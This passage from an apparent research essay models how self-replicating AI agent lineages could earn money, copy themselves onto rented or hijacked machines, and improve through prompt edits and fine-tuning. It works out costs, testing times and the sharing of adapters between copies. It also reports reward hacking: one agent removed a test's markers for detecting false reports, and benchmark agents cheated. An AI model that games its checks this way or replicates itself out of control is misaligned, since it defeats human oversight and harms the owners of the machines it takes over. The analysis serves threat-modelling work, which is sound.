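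Its death rate would probably be higher, though, because the owner of a hijacked machine would want to remove the agent, while a cloud company has a reason to keep a paying customer. If owners took a median of 10 days to remove it, the death rate would be about 0.07 per day. With each agent making one copy every 100 hours, the population would double in about 4 days. If the median fell below about 3 days, the population would shrink.

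Higher rents encourage providers to offer more GPUs. Ornn recorded a 13% increase in listed A100 capacity over six months in which rents rose by 20%. But owners of hijacked machines respond by fixing the weaknesses that allowed the hijacking, which leaves fewer machines for the next copy.

Stolen accounts can supply a lot of computing for a short time. GajShield's *Attackers steal METR API key and consume AI credits* describes a theft of about $600,000 in credits. At $24 per agent per day, that would run 1,000 agents for 25 days. But they would all stop as soon as the owner canceled the key, so modeling their risk as a constant death rate for each agent would be misleading.

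### When agents pool their income

Qu and colleagues describe several ways for copies to handle money. Each copy can keep its own wallet, all copies can share one, or each can keep some of its income and pay the rest into a common fund. The choice affects which copies can afford to reproduce.

Suppose 95 agents earn $30 a day and 5 earn $500. As before, running an agent costs $36 a day and starting a copy costs $36. If each agent keeps its own money, the 95 lose $6 a day and start no copies. The other 5 can each afford a copy every 1.9 hours, so together they start 64 copies a day. Averaged over all 100 agents, this is one copy per agent every 1.6 days, although no agent copies itself at that interval.

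If the agents share a wallet, their total surplus is $1,750 a day, enough for 49 copies. That is fewer than before because the rich agents cover the poor ones' losses, which keeps the poor ones running. If the group instead let a single agent spend the whole surplus, that agent would start a copy every 30 minutes. After ten days it would have about 490 copies, each one generation away from it. The mean parental age would then be 10 days and rise by a day every day.

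Honeybee workers similarly feed a queen who lays nearly all the eggs. For agents that pool their income, the useful record is how many copies each agent has started and how old it was when it started each one.

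## Prompt and scaffold changes: making a variant versus testing it

An agent that lacks the resources to run another copy can still change its own prompt. Writing the new prompt takes seconds to minutes and needs no second computer. Testing whether it works better takes much longer, and selection can't act on the change until it has affected how well agents do. The length of the selection cycle for prompts and scaffolds therefore depends mostly on testing time.

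### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose an agent completes half of its tasks, and a new line in its prompt would raise that to 60%. The cycle for this edit has four steps:

1. The agent writes the new line, which takes about a minute.
2. Some copies work with the old prompt and some with the new one, until the results differ clearly.
3. The agent compares the two success rates, which takes seconds.
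4. It sends the new prompt to its other copies, which also takes seconds.

The second step takes nearly all the time, because luck affects the results. If each version attempted only 20 tasks, the better one would complete fewer than the old one about one time in five. Statisticians use a rule of thumb for how many tasks each version should attempt:

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $p$ is the average of the two success rates and $\delta$ is the difference between them. With this many tasks, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$, and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. The 16 comes from requiring the true difference to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$.

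Detecting a rise in success rate from 50% to 60% takes about 400 tasks per version, or 800 for the two versions. If each task takes an hour and 20 copies work in parallel, the test takes 40 hours. Writing the edits takes one minute, so an agent that wrote them twice as fast would save 30 seconds.

| Success rate rises from 50% to | Tasks per version | Time with 20 copies | Time with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
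| 80% | 40 | 4 hours | 3 days |
| 70% | 96 | 10 hours | 8 days |
| 60% | 400 | 40 hours | 33 days |
| 55% | 1,600 | 7 days | 4 months |
| 52% | 10,000 | 6 weeks | More than 2 years |

Halving the improvement quadruples the number of tasks needed to confirm it, because the formula squares the difference. Testing can therefore reveal a very good or very bad edit within hours, but confirming a small improvement takes weeks.

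A lineage with more copies finishes the test sooner, but the total amount of work stays the same. On a GPU that rents for $1.50 an hour, 800 hours of testing cost $1,200, enough to start 33 copies at $36 each. The test costs almost nothing extra if the tasks are paying jobs that the agents would do anyway. But then testing goes only as fast as clients bring work, and clients who get the worse version may not come back.

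After the first comparison, the winner already has 400 results, so testing the next edit against it takes only 20 hours. Giving both versions the same tasks also saves time, because neither can get an easier set by luck. If the versions get different results on only a fifth of the tasks, about 160 tasks each are enough to detect the rise from 50% to 60%.

### Searches that researchers have measured

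Several research systems run this cycle automatically. *Promptbreeder* (2023) describes an early system that evolves prompts, and *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient one. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), coding agents rewrite their own scaffolds. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which an agent that carries out AI research rewrites its own scaffold.

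| System | Size of the search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Promptbreeder | 50 prompts at a time for 20 to 30 generations, with 100 questions per test | 83.9% on school math problems |
| GEPA | 1,839 to 7,051 trials for each of six kinds of task | Average gain of 9.6 points with one model and 12.2 with another |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 variants in about 2 weeks, for about $22,000 | Rise from 20% to 50% on software tasks |
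| AIDE² | 99 variants in 8 days | Rise in overall grade from 0.703 to 0.778 |

GEPA tries a prompt on a few tasks, then shows a model what happened, including any error messages, and asks it for a better prompt. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set. Agrawal and colleagues found that most of the trials went into this larger test, which served only to choose between prompts. By the time GEPA found its best prompts, the model had used only 79 to 737 trials to learn what to change.

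How long such a search takes depends on the tasks. With 20 trials running in parallel, 7,051 trials take about 6 hours if each lasts a minute, but about 15 days if each lasts an hour. GEPA worked on short problems such as trivia and math questions. Improving an agent at day-long jobs would take far more time for the same number of trials.

The Darwin Gödel Machine saves money by testing in stages. Each new agent first attempts 10 software tasks to check whether it can still edit code. Only 51% could. Those agents attempt 50 more tasks, and the best of them another 140. A 60-task test cost about $350, so testing must have accounted for roughly three-quarters of the $22,000 or more. At that price per task, the 800-task comparison would cost about $4,700. With a cheaper model and easier programming tasks, 60 tasks cost $5, and the same comparison would cost $67.

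By the rule of thumb, a 60-task test can reliably detect only differences of about 26 percentage points or more. That is enough to confirm the overall gain of 30 points, but not most of the individual steps. The system compensates by keeping every working agent as a possible parent, including those with poor scores. Two of its best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents. When the researchers always chose the top scorer as the parent, the search reached only 40%, and when they kept only the latest working agent, it reached 23%.

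AIDE² is stricter because a variant replaces the current best agent only if it gets a higher grade on hidden data. It tried a new variant about every 2 hours but kept only 7 of 99, or one every 27 hours. Srikanth and colleagues say that testing a variant cost much more than proposing it, so they used an expensive model, Claude Opus 4.7, to write the changes and a cheap one, Gemini 3 Flash, to run the variants. Most of the gains carried over when they later ran the final scaffold on stronger models, although Claude Fable 5 hardly improved on one of the two benchmarks. Agents in a lineage could also test their edits on a cheap model, but the results might not hold for the model they normally use.

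Each cycle of making and testing an edit lasts less than a day, but adaptation is much slower because most cycles end without an improvement. Suppose 7 in every 100 edits raise the success rate by ten points and the rest do nothing. If a lineage tests each edit for 20 hours, it will adopt on average 5.6 useful edits and 2.3 useless ones of every 100 edits tested. Those 100 tests take 2,000 hours, so the lineage gains a useful edit about every 15 days. If half of the edits break the agent and a one-hour check catches them, the wait falls to about 8 days.

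It is harder still to test whether an edit makes an agent better at improving itself. Srikanth and colleagues had one of their improved agents rewrite agents and compared it with the human-designed agent that had done so before. Each ran three searches of 50 steps, and the average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The comparison was inconclusive, and they considered a decisive one too expensive because each trial is an entire search.

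Other systems differ in how long they wait before judging a variant. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. It can use an edit within minutes, but a single task can't show whether the edit helps in general. The survey also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants do. This measure is closer to evolutionary fitness, but the system has to produce the descendants before it can test them.

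### Judging an edit without trials

A capable agent might not need all these trials. Programmers often see that a change will help without running the program hundreds of times, and an agent that could do this reliably would shorten its selection cycle from days to minutes. Some edits clearly need little testing, such as a repair to a tool that crashes every time, where one successful run is enough to show that the repair worked.

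The results from AIDE² suggest that most edits are harder to judge. The agent that proposed the changes could study earlier variants and their grades, so the variation was directed, yet 92 of its 99 proposals failed to beat the current best. Two further runs kept only two and four changes. Several rejected variants came within the noise of the best grade, so some may have been real improvements that scored badly by chance. Many other rejected changes were standard methods from the research literature that made the agent clearly worse.

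Even an accepted variant can contain changes that do nothing. The final agent had a rule for avoiding candidates with one lucky high score, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on later runs, they found that it had never changed which candidate the agent chose.

One rejected variant of AIDE² relied on a language model's judgment to compare candidate solutions in pairs and pick the winners. Its grade was 0.09 below that of the current best agent, the largest drop among the examples that Srikanth and colleagues list. This is only one variant, and it judged solutions to tasks, not edits to an agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, one useful change was to have a model choose the best of several attempts at a task.

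Srikanth and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which reviewers rated language models' research ideas as more novel than those of human experts, but the advantage shrank once people carried out the ideas. A 2023 result from Promptbreeder was also surprising. Its best prompt for school math problems was little more than the word "SOLUTION", which probably no one would have chosen without trying it.

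Newer models may well judge edits better than Claude Opus 4.7 did. Even if an agent still needed trials, rejecting half of the useless edits on sight would nearly halve the time between useful ones. But however well an agent understands its own prompt, it has to ask clients to find out how many will agree to pay in advance.

### Testing several variants in each round

An agent can also make several variants at once and keep the best. Lo and Zhao model how much this helps after a change in the environment has left most of a population with outdated behavior. In each round, an agent makes $n$ variants, and each variant closes a random part of the gap between the current behavior and the best one. An evaluator picks the variant that comes closest, and learning then closes a further fraction $\lambda$ of the remaining gap. In the long run, the growth that the population loses through its poor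 behavior shrinks exponentially, at a rate per round of

$$\kappa = -2\ln(1-\lambda) + 2G_n$$

The first term comes from learning and the second from testing variants. On the easiest problems, a single variant can close almost the whole gap, and $G_n = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$. This sum grows roughly as $\ln n$, so the variants add about $2\ln n$ to the rate. More exactly, ten variants add 5.9 and a hundred add 10.4, so testing ten times as many variants less than doubles the rate.

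On harder problems, no variant can close more than a fraction $\rho$ of the gap, so the second term cannot exceed $-2\ln(1-\rho)$, however many variants the agent makes. If $\rho$ is one half, this limit is about 1.4.

Lo and Zhao simulated a case with $\rho = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, in which one agent in 10,000 had the best behavior at the start. Reducing the loss to 1% of its initial value took 145 generations through survival alone and 22 when agents also learned and passed on what they learned. It took 6.2 generations when they also made one variant per generation, and 3.9 when they made ten.

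These figures are in generations. If agents test variants one after another, and each test takes as long as the learning step, a generation lasts as long as 2 learning steps with one variant and 11 with ten. The whole process then takes as long as about 12 learning steps with one variant and 43 with ten. Making ten variants is faster only if the agents can test several at the same time.

The model also assumes the evaluator never makes a mistake. Real tests are noisy, so testing more variants also makes it more likely that one will score well by luck. Suppose ten variants all have a true success rate of 50%, and each attempts 60 tasks. The best score will be about 60% on average, and an agent that relies on it will treat that variant as a large improvement.

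### When the test rewards the wrong thing

A test can also be precise but measure the wrong thing. In another version of their model, Lo and Zhao set the evaluator's target to a behavior other than the best one. The agents approach that target exactly as fast as they would approach the best behavior, and more variants get them there sooner. Their measured performance keeps improving, but their true performance settles below the best possible.

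Survival can eventually correct the error, because agents with the truly best behavior still leave more offspring. But their advantage is small if the wrong target is close to the right one. In Lo and Zhao's simulated case, the best behavior is to choose one of two actions 60% of the time. If the evaluator favored 55% instead, the rare agents with the best behavior would need about 1,800 generations to make up half of the population, while the others would get close to 55% in fewer than ten.

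Lo and Zhao give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Researchers were testing whether agents falsely reported using their tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the test relied on to detect false reports, although the false reports remained.

Hidden tests help with this problem. In AIDE², the agents never saw the data used to decide which variant to keep. About a quarter of the rejected variants that received a grade had beaten the current best on the visible results but not on the hidden ones, so a search that relied on visible results could have accepted them. Srikanth and colleagues also checked how often the agents wrote code that ran fast in an isolated speed test but lost most of its advantage, or crashed, in real use. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, although the search did not select for a lower rate.

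An independent agent would struggle to set up such a test for itself because it could usually read whatever it had hidden, but its income and survival are harder to fake.

### Selection by survival

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used survival as the only form of selection. In each run, 20 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They all used the same model and differed only in their prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charged them one unit for each token they wrote.

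When an agent ran out of money, it left the market and a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The model that reworded the prompts had no information about the market, and the agents received no feedback on their performance, so the changes were not aimed at improving results. In a third condition, two randomly chosen agents left each round, and their replacements copied random survivors.

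| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Agents removed per round | Founders with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 0.74 | 5.1 |
| Charge for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.99 | 1.3 |
| Random removal | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 2 | 6.7 |

Each figure is an average over ten runs. The changes under random removal were not statistically significant, but they may mean that rewording tends to make prompts more thorough even without selection.

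In the market that charged for tokens, all 20 agents in the last round descended from a single founder in 8 of the 10 runs, after only about 50 replacements. This never happened with the same number of replacements under random removal, so selection must have been the main cause. The market with fines adapted without such a takeover. Accuracy there rose to 94% with only about 18 replacements per run, and the largest lineage made up 47% of the final population on average.

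Selection was fast because the markets were harsh. In both, the average founder lost more than 200 units a round and could last only about five rounds. In the market with fines, agents broke even at 80% accuracy, so by the end most were making money and few went bankrupt. In the other market, agents had to write 100 tokens or fewer per answer to break even, but they still averaged 160 in the last round, so bankruptcies continued.

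Survival is also an imperfect test. Pilgrim and colleagues charged only for tokens, but accuracy collapsed along with token use, because the model needs to write out its working to get the sums right. The market paid for wrong answers too, so nothing stopped the decline in accuracy. Real clients would probably refuse to pay for wrong sums, but they often can't check more complicated work.

Outside such a simulation, shutdowns usually give a much weaker signal. Suppose a lineage has filled all the computers it can reach and has a death rate of 0.2 per day, while a variant has a death rate of 0.15. If the variant starts as a single agent, its line has a 75% chance of dying out through bad luck. If it survives and reaches 1% of the population, it needs another 92 days to reach half. If both death rates were ten times lower, the rise from 1% to half would take two and a half years.

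Deliberate testing isn't much faster when it measures shutdowns, because an agent that runs for five days can attempt 120 one-hour tasks but provides only one shutdown to count. Standard formulas for comparing survival rates require about 380 shutdowns to detect this difference reliably. With 20 copies running at a time, and each one replaced when it stops, that would take more than three months.

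To get results faster, an agent therefore has to measure something it can observe many times a day, such as its income per job, and assume that changes that raise income also help it survive. This is often reasonable, since agents that run out of money stop running. But if the best-paid jobs are also the most likely to get an agent shut down, the lineage could adapt for weeks in ways that hurt its survival before the shutdowns revealed the problem.

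## Fine-tuning as a generation: time, compute and skill

An agent that runs an open model can change its weights as well as its prompt. Fine-tuning takes hours, not the minute it takes to write a new prompt, and it needs a GPU with plenty of memory. In return, it can teach the agent things that are hard to put into instructions. AI companies take months to a year over a full cycle of training and deployment. An agent's own run would be much smaller, with four steps:

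1. The agent collects or generates examples of the behavior it wants.
2. It trains the model on them.
3. It tests the new weights against the old ones.
4. It loads the new weights and sends them to any relatives that will use them.

As with an edited prompt, the run adds a generation of agents only if a new agent starts with the result.

The main example here is a 27-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of text, about as much as a hundred novels. That amount is realistic, since *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test in which agents improve a model over five rounds, allows up to 15 million tokens per round.

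Collecting the training text can take seconds or days. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten agents trained models for several days, and all ten used public data, which an agent can download almost immediately. An agent training on its own work would have to produce the text first. At 50 tokens per second, one agent would take 2.3 days to produce 10 million tokens, even if all of them were worth learning from, while twenty agents working in parallel would take less than 3 hours.

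### Arithmetic and memory

During training, the model predicts each token of an example from the tokens before it. The training program then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction. The results, one number per weight, are called gradients, and the program uses them to adjust all the weights to make the correct token more likely.

Making the prediction takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating the gradients takes about 4 more. The total is therefore

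$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For 27 billion parameters and 10 million tokens, this comes to $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations. An A100 has a peak speed of $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, and training programs often reach about 40% of the peak:

$$\frac{1.6 \times 10^{18}}{0.4 \times 3.12 \times 10^{14}} \approx 13{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 3.6 \text{ hours}$$

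But the agent can't do this on one A100 if it trains all the weights, which is called full fine-tuning. In a common set-up, this takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages used to calculate each update. With 27 billion parameters, this adds up to 432 GB. The larger version of the A100 has 80 GB, so the run would stop with a memory error before it had trained on a single example. The agent would need at least six such cards, and in practice probably eight, because intermediate results take up memory too.

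LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. Most of a model's weights are in large tables called matrices. A 5,120-by-5,120 matrix holds 26 million numbers. LoRA trains two thin matrices, one with 16 columns and the other with 16 rows, and adds their product to the original. Together, the thin matrices hold only 164,000 numbers. Across the whole model, they form an adapter of roughly 100 million parameters, which fills a 200 MB file. Only the adapter needs gradients and running averages, so the run fits on one 80 GB card.

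QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to about 4 bits each, while the adapter keeps its full precision. The same model then fits on a 24 GB gaming card if the training examples are short.

| Method | Memory for a 27-billion-parameter model, before intermediate results | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 432 GB | Eight 80 GB GPUs |
| LoRA | 56 GB | One 80 GB GPU |
| QLoRA | 16 GB | One 24 GB GPU |
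| Reinforcement learning with LoRA | 56 GB, plus working memory for every attempt in progress | One 80 GB GPU at best, usually several |

LoRA saves far more memory than time. It doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights, which removes about a third of the arithmetic. But when memory is short, training programs usually discard intermediate results and recompute them later, which adds that third back. The estimate of 3.6 hours is therefore about right for LoRA on one A100.

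Memory is an even tighter limit for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the models that copied itself in the Palisade tests, uses 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters per token. An A100 would need only 1.3 hours to do the arithmetic for 10 million tokens, but full fine-tuning would require about 2 TB of memory.

### What a run costs

The 3.6-hour run costs $5.40 at the $1.50 an hour used earlier for a rented GPU. An H100 is about three times as fast and would finish in 1.1 hours, for about $3 at the October price of $2.74 an hour. A 24 GB card at $0.22 an hour would need 16 hours or more and cost about $3.50. An agent with a surplus of $14 a day could save $5.40 in about 9 hours, but would need 2.6 days to save the $36 for a new copy.

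An agent that trains on its own GPU pays no extra rent, but it can't work in the meantime. If it earns $50 a day, it loses $7.50 of income while it trains. An hour of full fine-tuning on eight H100s costs $22, which is still less than a copy, but the agent has to find eight connected GPUs to rent together.

These prices are for a single successful run. In *ComputeWise* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose among nine training methods for a language model. Its tokens cost about $2, while the GPU time it held cost about $520. Across eight leading models, 52% of the GPU time went to work needed for the answer, 22% went to unnecessary work, and the GPUs sat idle for the other 26%. Reminders and other simple fixes didn't solve the problem, but a better scaffold removed more than 80% of the extra time for five models. An agent could therefore shorten its fine-tuning runs considerably by editing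 its scaffold first.

Data can also cost more than training. The cheapest model in *AutoDataBench* spent $4.81 on each usable training task. At that price, 2,400 tasks would cost about $11,500.

### Why reinforcement learning takes longer

The calculation so far assumes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or a judge scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Because training slightly changes the model, it then has to make new attempts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) identifies these new attempts as the main difference in compute, since supervised fine-tuning can reuse the same data.

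Generating attempts is slow because a model writes one token at a time and the GPU has to read the weights from memory for each one. An A100 reads about 2 TB per second, so reading 54 GB of weights takes 27 milliseconds, which limits a single attempt to 37 tokens per second however fast the GPU does arithmetic. The GPU can work on many attempts at once, but then the whole group has to wait for the longest. In one case in *EfficientRollout* (2026), 99% of attempts finished within 30 seconds, but the last one took 123.

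*History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generating attempts took 84% of training time for a coding model and 91% for a math model, with answers limited to 16,000 tokens. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, generation took over 95%. For a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, one round of attempts typically takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *SortedRL* (2026), and a training run can need hundreds of rounds.

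*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports the total compute used to train two models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 including failed runs, and all their other training took 327. At the October price of an H100, the 2,472 hours would cost about $6,800 and the other training about $900. The longer stage for the larger model took 76 hours. An agent with a surplus of $14 a day would need more than a year to save $6,800.

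In that project's first stage, scoring the attempts took a total of 0.003 hours, or about 11 seconds, over 150 rounds. An agent that learned from real jobs would wait much longer for its scores. If each job lasted an hour, 300 rounds would take at least 12.5 days, however many GPUs the agent had. If the score were the client's payment and it arrived two weeks after the job, the 300 rounds would take more than 11 years. The agent would have to train on something it could measure sooner, and it might choose the wrong thing to measure.

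### Can agents do this unaided?

Fine-tuning takes skill as well as hardware. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested that skill by giving agents 10 hours on one H100 to improve a small model on one test, such as math problems or medical questions. The agents got no training data or code to start from. They worked on four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The researchers compared the results with versions that the models' developers had fine-tuned.

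In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a 4-billion-parameter model at programming. Its first training attempt used 203,178 examples and timed out after 5 hours 43 minutes with 38% done. A rough calculation beforehand would have avoided this attempt, which took more than half of the run's total time. With about 4 hours left, the agent cut the set to 20,000 examples and finished training. It then fixed a missing file, tested the model and trained once more. The success rate rose from 0% to 37% in 9 hours 20 minutes, and the agent's tokens cost $4.62.

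Later tests changed the agents, the budget or the size of the model. *TrainExplorer* (2026) repeated the 10-hour test with newer agents and added a scaffold that draws on a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training at a time. In *RSI-Master*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a team of agents 12 hours, with some agents reviewing the others' experiments. In *RSI Arena*, each agent had six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 worth of tokens to turn a 30-billion-parameter base model into a useful assistant.

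*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), from Anthropic and its fellows program, is the largest study of familiar alignment failures. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one failure of a small model, such as deception or flattery. For up to 48 hours, they proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, and shared their results. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to 8 hours to develop an idea.

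| Test | Budget | Best result by agents | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank and colleagues, March 2026 | 10 hours, one H100 | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| *TrainExplorer*, November 2026 | 10 hours, one 80 GB GPU | 36.2% with a general scaffold, 39.0% with the new one | 51.1% |
| Du and colleagues, September 2026 | 12 hours, one H100 | 54.5% (one model, different average) | 66.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, October 2026 | 6 days, 1,000 GPU-hours, $300 | 76% of the gap between the base model and Nvidia's version | 100% by definition |
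| Chen and colleagues, August 2026 | Up to 48 hours, five agents | Beat the best human idea on all seven failures compared | Overtaken after 6.4 hours on average |

Scores on the 10-hour test have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, only slightly above the 7.5% of the untrained models. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. The 39.0% in November came from GLM-5.2, the open model that could copy itself in Zhou and Freeman's simplified tests. An agent built on it might therefore be able to both copy itself and train a small model.

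Even these low scores can overstate the agents' skill at training models. Rank and colleagues found that the base models scored 18.1% without any training if the prompt included a few worked examples. Much of the early progress came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The March audit also flagged 23 cases of cheating, most of which involved training on the test questions or close copies of them. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mainly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. An agent that does this when training its own successor wastes a cycle, because the new weights are no better.

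The comparison with human researchers also favors the agents, because the 28 researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. An agent still costs far less, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

For a self-copying agent, the more serious problem is the starting point. These agents mostly trained base models, and the results usually performed worse than the developer's version. An agent that runs Qwen3.6-27B already has the developer's version, so it would have to improve on that. There is better evidence that agents can do this for narrow skills than for general ones. In March, an agent trained a small Google model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Du and colleagues' agents trained a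 35-billion-parameter model that beat the developer's version on two tests of coding and scientific programming. A lineage that earned its money from one kind of job might need to improve only the skills for that job.

There is also some evidence of agents improving a model that had already had some of this training. An earlier version of the Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), describes how Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. That set contained only about 2,400 examples, drawn from simple templates and public data.

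### How much of the time is training

Training often takes up less than half of the cycle. If one of Chen and colleagues' teams tried 150 methods in the full 48 hours, each agent spent about 1.6 hours on a method, including half an hour of training. It spent the rest reading, writing code, waiting for approval and testing. With larger models, more of the time goes to training or waiting for a GPU. In the ten-week project described in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), these took up about 90% of the time, so an agent that thought twice as fast would have finished only about 5% sooner.

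Better training code can shorten fine-tuning until it reaches the GPU's peak speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test in which models speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Speedups like these are possible only when the original code is slow. The 3.6-hour run already uses 40% of the A100's peak speed, so even code that reached the full peak speed would take 1.4 hours.

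Spending more time and money doesn't reliably produce a better model either. In *RSI Arena*, Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 GPU-hours, which would cost about $52 on H100s. People preferred the model it produced to those of two agents that had used about 1,000 GPU-hours each. Rank and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 made little further progress after 5 hours.

Testing can take longer than all of this. With 20 copies, confirming that new weights raise the success rate on hour-long jobs from 50% to 60% takes 40 hours, the same as for a new prompt. With LoRA, training and testing together would take about 44 hours.

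### Editing weights without training

In late 2026, several papers described a shortcut. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model diagnosed its own mistakes and edited its weights in a single conversation. Its accuracy on 490 new problems then rose by 6.6 percentage points. Because the method needs no gradients or running averages, it should require much less memory than full fine-tuning.

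In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter model repeat the process, with each edited model writing the next edit. They call each round a generation, although no new agent appears. Over five rounds, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on the problems they used to choose the edits, but by only about 1.5 points on problems not used in the process. By the rule of thumb for comparing prompts, an agent would need more than 13,000 tasks per version to confirm such a small gain.

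Model size seems to matter, but the results conflict. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) tested four model sizes, and only the 27-billion-parameter model found an edit that held. In *Self-WSP* (2026), the best runs of a 0.8-billion-parameter model more than quadrupled its score on a math test, while typical runs soon plateaued. If the method becomes reliable, the training step could shrink from hours to the length of a conversation, but testing would take as long as it does now.

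### Agents on closed models

An agent that uses a closed commercial model can't do any of this to its own weights, because it never has them. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, the agent can pay for a run, but the fine-tuned model stays on the developer's servers and disappears if the developer closes the account. Claude Sonnet 5 could train Claude Opus 4.8 only because Anthropic gave it access.

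The agent could train an open model and run its next copy on it. Most of the tests measured this, since the models doing the training were usually much stronger than the ones they trained. GPT-6 Astra produced the best model in *RSI Arena*, but it was a 30-billion-parameter assistant whose human ratings, adjusted for length and formatting, were about equal to those of Nvidia's version. As with the Claude agents that installed a Qwen model, the weaker successor would have to carry out the next round.

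### Damage to abilities that nobody tested

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for many tasks, so a run can improve one ability and damage another. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered scores on math, general knowledge or instruction following. They warn that their methods may still harm abilities they didn't measure.

In *RSI Arena*, for example, each agent had three more days after the first six to improve its model using people's votes. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash fell 18 points on the measure of progress toward Nvidia's version, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the tests required. Its score for giving harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents' instructions had not mentioned safety.

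Fine-tuning could also damage an agent's ability to copy itself. For example, a run might make the agent better at paid writing but lower its success rate at setting up a copy from 33% to 20%. Its income would rise at once, so the new weights would look like an improvement. But it would now need an average of five attempts per copy instead of three, and it might not find this out for days. Detecting the drop in advance would take nearly 200 copying attempts with each version. If the success rate fell to zero, the agent would earn well but leave no descendants, much like the mutants that took over Hintze's population and then died out.

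LoRA makes such mistakes easier to undo, because the original weights stay intact and the agent can remove the adapter. To undo full fine-tuning, the agent needs to have kept a 54 GB copy of the original weights, or it has to download them again.

### One agent trains and its relatives share the result

An adapter is also small enough to send to every relative. Over a home connection at 20 Mbit/s, a 200 MB adapter takes 80 seconds to send, while the full weights take 6 hours. Sending the adapter to 99 relatives one after another takes 2.2 hours, compared with 25 days for the full weights. If each agent starts passing the adapter on once it arrives, all 100 have it in about 9 minutes. The relatives must run the same base model, because an adapter consists of changes to one particular set of weights.

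Sharing also divides the cost, so a $5.40 run comes to about 5 cents per agent in a lineage of 100. They can share the testing too. Only one of the agents needs the skill to train a model, or a GPU with enough memory to do it.

The interval between fine-tuning runs can therefore be much longer for one agent than for its lineage. If each of a lineage's 100 agents completes one run every 30 days, at different times, the lineage produces a new adapter every 7.2 hours on average.

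For improvements to build on one another, each training run has to start from the tested result of the last. At 44 hours for training and testing, the lineage can complete at most 16 such steps a month, not 100. Two agents that start from the same weights and train separately produce alternative adapters, and combining them may make both worse. Extra agents can try more adapters at each step or speed up the testing, but the training still takes 3.6 hours on one A100.

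Sharing an adapter spreads hidden damage just as quickly. If all 100 agents load an adapter that impairs copying, the whole lineage stops growing at once. The agents could avoid this by first testing whether a few of them can still make copies with the adapter. But if each agent starts a copy only every 2.6 days, the test would add days to a cycle in which sending the file takes minutes.

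## Bacterial and viral generation times in the laboratory and in hosts

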